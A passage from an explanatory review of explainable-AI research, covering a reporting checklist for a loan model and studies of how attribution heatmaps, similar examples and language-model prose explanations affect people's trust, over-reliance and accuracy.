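| 1. The model and the exact output explained | Boosted decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. The units, and any processing of the scores before display | 14 columns |
| 3. The baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4. How the method fills in missing units | Marginal filling-in |
| 5. The path or sampling plan | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. The mathematical properties that hold | Scores add up to the difference from the baseline, among others |
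| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8. The result of a randomisation test | Similarity below 0.1 to scores from a randomised model |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change when noise is added to the input. The example doesn't include a measure of stability, which item 9 requires. Item 8 also needs to be adapted for decision trees, because they don't have weights like those of a neural network. Shuffling the labels and retraining would be a natural substitute.

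A figure such as 0.012 is hard to interpret by itself. In the breast-scan study, an area of 0.347 was no better than a random order with one fill, while 0.336 was far better than random with another. Reports of a deletion test should therefore also state the fill and the score of a random order under the same conditions.

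## What readers do with explanations

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help its reader. Some researchers ask people which explanations they like or trust. Others measure whether people judge a model more accurately with an explanation than without one, for example by noticing a fault or rejecting a wrong prediction. The explanations people like or trust are often different from the ones that help them judge the model.

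### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

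| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues built the fault in, so they knew the right answer to both questions. Their result shows that LIME can draw attention to a fault that is visible, occupies a separate part of the picture and is easy to name. It can't show that explanations help people tell bad models from good ones, because the students saw no good model. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have lowered trust just as much. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look.

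Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a comparison. The newsgroup classifier described earlier was right on 94.0% of its test messages but only 57.3% of new web pages about Christianity and atheism. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone who went by the test messages would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online saw a few explained messages from each, and most picked the better one. Other participants improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Three rounds of this, each with new people who spent an average of 3.6 minutes, produced a much better classifier. The participants didn't need to know any machine learning to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

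### Which explanations people prefer

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared six explanation methods on photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings. For each question, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better one. In total, 455 people gave 4,970 valid responses. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options, so 50% means no preference. Anchor explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and the last method in the table shows the most similar training examples.

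| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48% | 70% | – | – |
| Anchor | 39% | 26% | – | – |
| SHAP | 34% | 60% | 35% | 33% |
| Gradient map | 39% | – | 46% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 51% | – | 48% | 42% |
| Similar examples | 90% | 44% | 71% | 85% |

Training examples similar to the input did much better than the other explanations except on tweets, where the nearest training tweets could seem unrelated to the input. The study left out tabular data, on the grounds that people usually model it with simpler methods than deep networks.

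Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that heatmaps did badly because a heatmap might highlight the sky behind an aeroplane instead of the aeroplane, or the flat parts of a heartbeat recording instead of the beats. If the model did use the sky, the heatmap was accurate and would have warned the reader of a shortcut, but people may have liked it less because it highlighted the sky. The percentages therefore measure plausibility. The researchers say their results don't show that any method is inherently superior.

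### Which explanations make people more accurate

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured how accurately people could judge whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw one kind of explanation. Of the 320 participants, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, many of them everyday objects, and 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant's score came from 30 photographs. A third of the photographs in the study were adversarial examples that made the classifier fail.

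| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and the three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that best preserves the classifier's score. On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly from one type of heatmap to another, but it was higher with the nearest photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people were less accurate when shown either the nearest photographs or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps than when shown only confidence scores.

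Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, without the adversarial ones, and compared it with that of the classifier alone, which accepted its own label whenever its confidence passed a threshold. On ImageNet, the classifier alone scored 80.8%, people with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the classifier alone scored 81.1% and people with heatmaps did worse, with a reported accuracy of 76.5%. But people who saw only the confidence score also did worse than the classifier, so much of the loss may have come from asking people who don't know dog breeds, rather than from the heatmaps. People shown the nearest photographs did slightly better than the classifier on dog breeds, at 82.9%.

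The object map came from a separate network that had no access to the classifier, so it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Yet on ordinary ImageNet photographs, all three kinds of map, including this one, beat the classifier alone by about 6 to 8 percentage points. People may have benefited simply from having the object pointed out to them.

Automatic scores poorly predicted which explanations helped people. Three measures of how well a heatmap matched the object's position, including the pointing game, had correlations with people's accuracy of between −0.12 and 0.22. Examples again helped more than heatmaps in a small test of machine-learning researchers, where the six who saw nearest photographs scored 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0%.

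### Why similar examples persuade

The nearest photographs in this experiment always came from the class that the classifier had predicted. When the classifier labeled a bee-eater a lorikeet, participants saw three lorikeets with blue and orange markings that the bee-eater lacked, so they could tell that the label was wrong. This visual check requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, but it fails when the viewer can't see the difference. For adversarial photographs of dogs, the nearest photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

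Examples may also persuade because readers supply the reason themselves. A reader can reject the reason suggested by a heatmap over the snow, but three photographs of wolves in snow suggest no particular reason, so a reader who expects a classifier to rely on the animals will see three similar animals. Similarly, a bank might show a refused applicant five past defaulters who all had low salaries, large debts and short credit histories. One reader will conclude that the debts mattered and another that the salary did, and both may be satisfied without learning which column lowered the score. This would help explain why people in Jeyakumar and colleagues' study liked examples so much, but neither study tested it directly.

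### Relying on the AI when it is wrong

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Higher average accuracy can make an explanation look helpful even when it increases over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, and a reader follows it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The reader's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If an explanation makes the reader follow the AI 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The reader is still no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and now accepts 90% of the AI's mistakes instead of 80%.

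In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw the model's own written reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw the reasons followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been correct. The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44).

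*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. When the AI was wrong, people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, at 59.0%. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people without AI experience switched only 51.0% of the time, averaged across explanation types.

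One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The critique recommends making users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter unjustified doubt without adding to unjustified confidence.

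### Examples and features on a loan application

Studies comparing examples with attributions on tabular data disagree. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites two. In one, on income prediction, examples raised accuracy when the AI was right, while attributions tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong. In the other, on stock trading, people over-relied on the AI more with examples than with attributions when it was confident but wrong.

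In one experiment, 288 people decided whether to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past applications, attributions, rules or counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a changed version of the application that would have led the AI to the opposite decision. No explanation improved participants' accuracy by the researchers' strict standard (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest, raising the odds of a correct decision by about half (p = 0.015), although participants found them harder to understand than attributions. Similar applications had no measurable effect, even though they looked almost the same as counterfactuals on the screen.

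The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow the prediction. Bank staff who see explanations alongside a large confidence figure may therefore respond mostly to the figure.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have also helped people in some studies. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved performance on average, and experiments in which heatmaps helped specialists find manufacturing defects and read medical images. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which attributions on text and tables helped people with tasks such as detecting fake reviews and predicting low blood oxygen from medical records. They also list a study of house prices in which attributions helped little and sometimes did harm.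 Specialists may benefit more because they can tell when a highlighted region makes no sense. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to over-rely on AI, and notes that people working with an AI often do better than people alone but no better than the AI alone.

The experiments so far don't show how much an explanation's accuracy matters to readers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled accuracy directly. They invented a rule for classifying wavy lines, so they knew exactly which stretch of each line decided its class. They showed 200 people highlights that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines.

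People predicted less well when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to readers. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand an explanation is least informative when the explanation is faulty.

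### Turning scores into prose

Many readers struggle with charts of attribution scores, so several systems use a language model to describe the scores in words. The language model explains another model's prediction, not its own answer.

Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios covering tables, text and images, with and without prose by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the prose raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 and their trust by 0.26, with the largest gains among people with little experience of such charts. The experiment did not measure whether their understanding was correct or their trust deserved. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues that did test understanding. In that study, stories based on SHAP scores greatly improved people's grasp of the model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

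Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models in place of human readers and found that adding prose explanations did not help them on five tasks about forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, the readers estimated how large a forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's past errors, and 39.2% with prose added, a difference well within chance. When the input was abnormal, the prose made them less likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable. The study is only weak evidence against Martens and colleagues' finding, because the readers were not people and the same two language models had written the prose.

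### Whether the prose matches the model

A writer who puts an explanation's scores into prose may misreport them or fill gaps with general knowledge. These errors add to any in the scores themselves, which may not describe the model accurately.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, such as SHAP, and writes up their results. The systems explained three AI players trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters in an open-world game. For each explanation, an evaluator wrote five predictions of what the player would do if something in the game changed. Software then made the changes and ran the player. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that came true.

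| Writer of the explanation | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools and a fixed procedure | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the player | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The last system, FAX, splits its draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones. If the draft says that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe. FAX then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without these tests brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from running the player in them.

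Each explanation produces its own predictions, and simple claims are easier to test, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. No people took part, so it is unclear whether readers would understand the players better. Testing the claims takes more than twice as much text processing per question.

FAX had no such advantage on three familiar tables, where it scored 0.70 and the language model without tools scored 0.74 (guessing would score 0.5). One table concerned whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and a language model needs no tools to infer that earlier crimes make this more likely. When Kim and colleagues removed the column for earlier crimes and retrained the model being explained, the score of the language model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54 on that table, because it had been describing what a sensible model would do.

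In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts whether mild memory problems will become Alzheimer's disease within three years. The model uses brain scans, spinal-fluid tests, a gene test and cheaper information such as age. Many patients lack some of these tests, so the software substitutes a value, such as an average, and attribution methods can then give credit to the substitute. Kamalov hid test results from 307 patients with complete records. Depending on how the software handled the gap, 12% to 23% of the total credit went to the hidden tests. With four tests missing, the share was 28% to 45%.

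Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports for doctors from the scores. When the instructions didn't indicate that a test was missing, the three open models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, mentioned the gap in 48% of cases. When the instructions named the missing tests, this rose to 88%, and reports cited a missing test as evidence about one-twentieth as often.

Doctors may most want to know whether ordering the missing test would change the prediction. The open models were right about this only 27% to 41% of the time. In 71% of their statements, they wrote that a test would make a difference, but adding the test result moved the predicted probability by 10 percentage points or more in 26% of all the statements. Always writing "no difference" would have been right about 74% of the time.

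Checking each statement and returning the wrong ones for revision raised accuracy to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for the fourth writer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the check required putting the hidden test result back and rerunning the model. A hospital could not do this for a patient who has not had the test, which is when it would most need the check.

The checking procedure also missed most errors about direction, such as saying that a feature raised the risk when its score showed the opposite. A separate review by language models found that 12% to 14% of the open models' statements about direction were wrong, with or without checking. Sonnet 5.5 made almost no such errors, although the reviewers were also Claude models. A doctor confirmed that 27 of 50 sampled reports by the open models contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient. The automatic check had flagged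 none of them.
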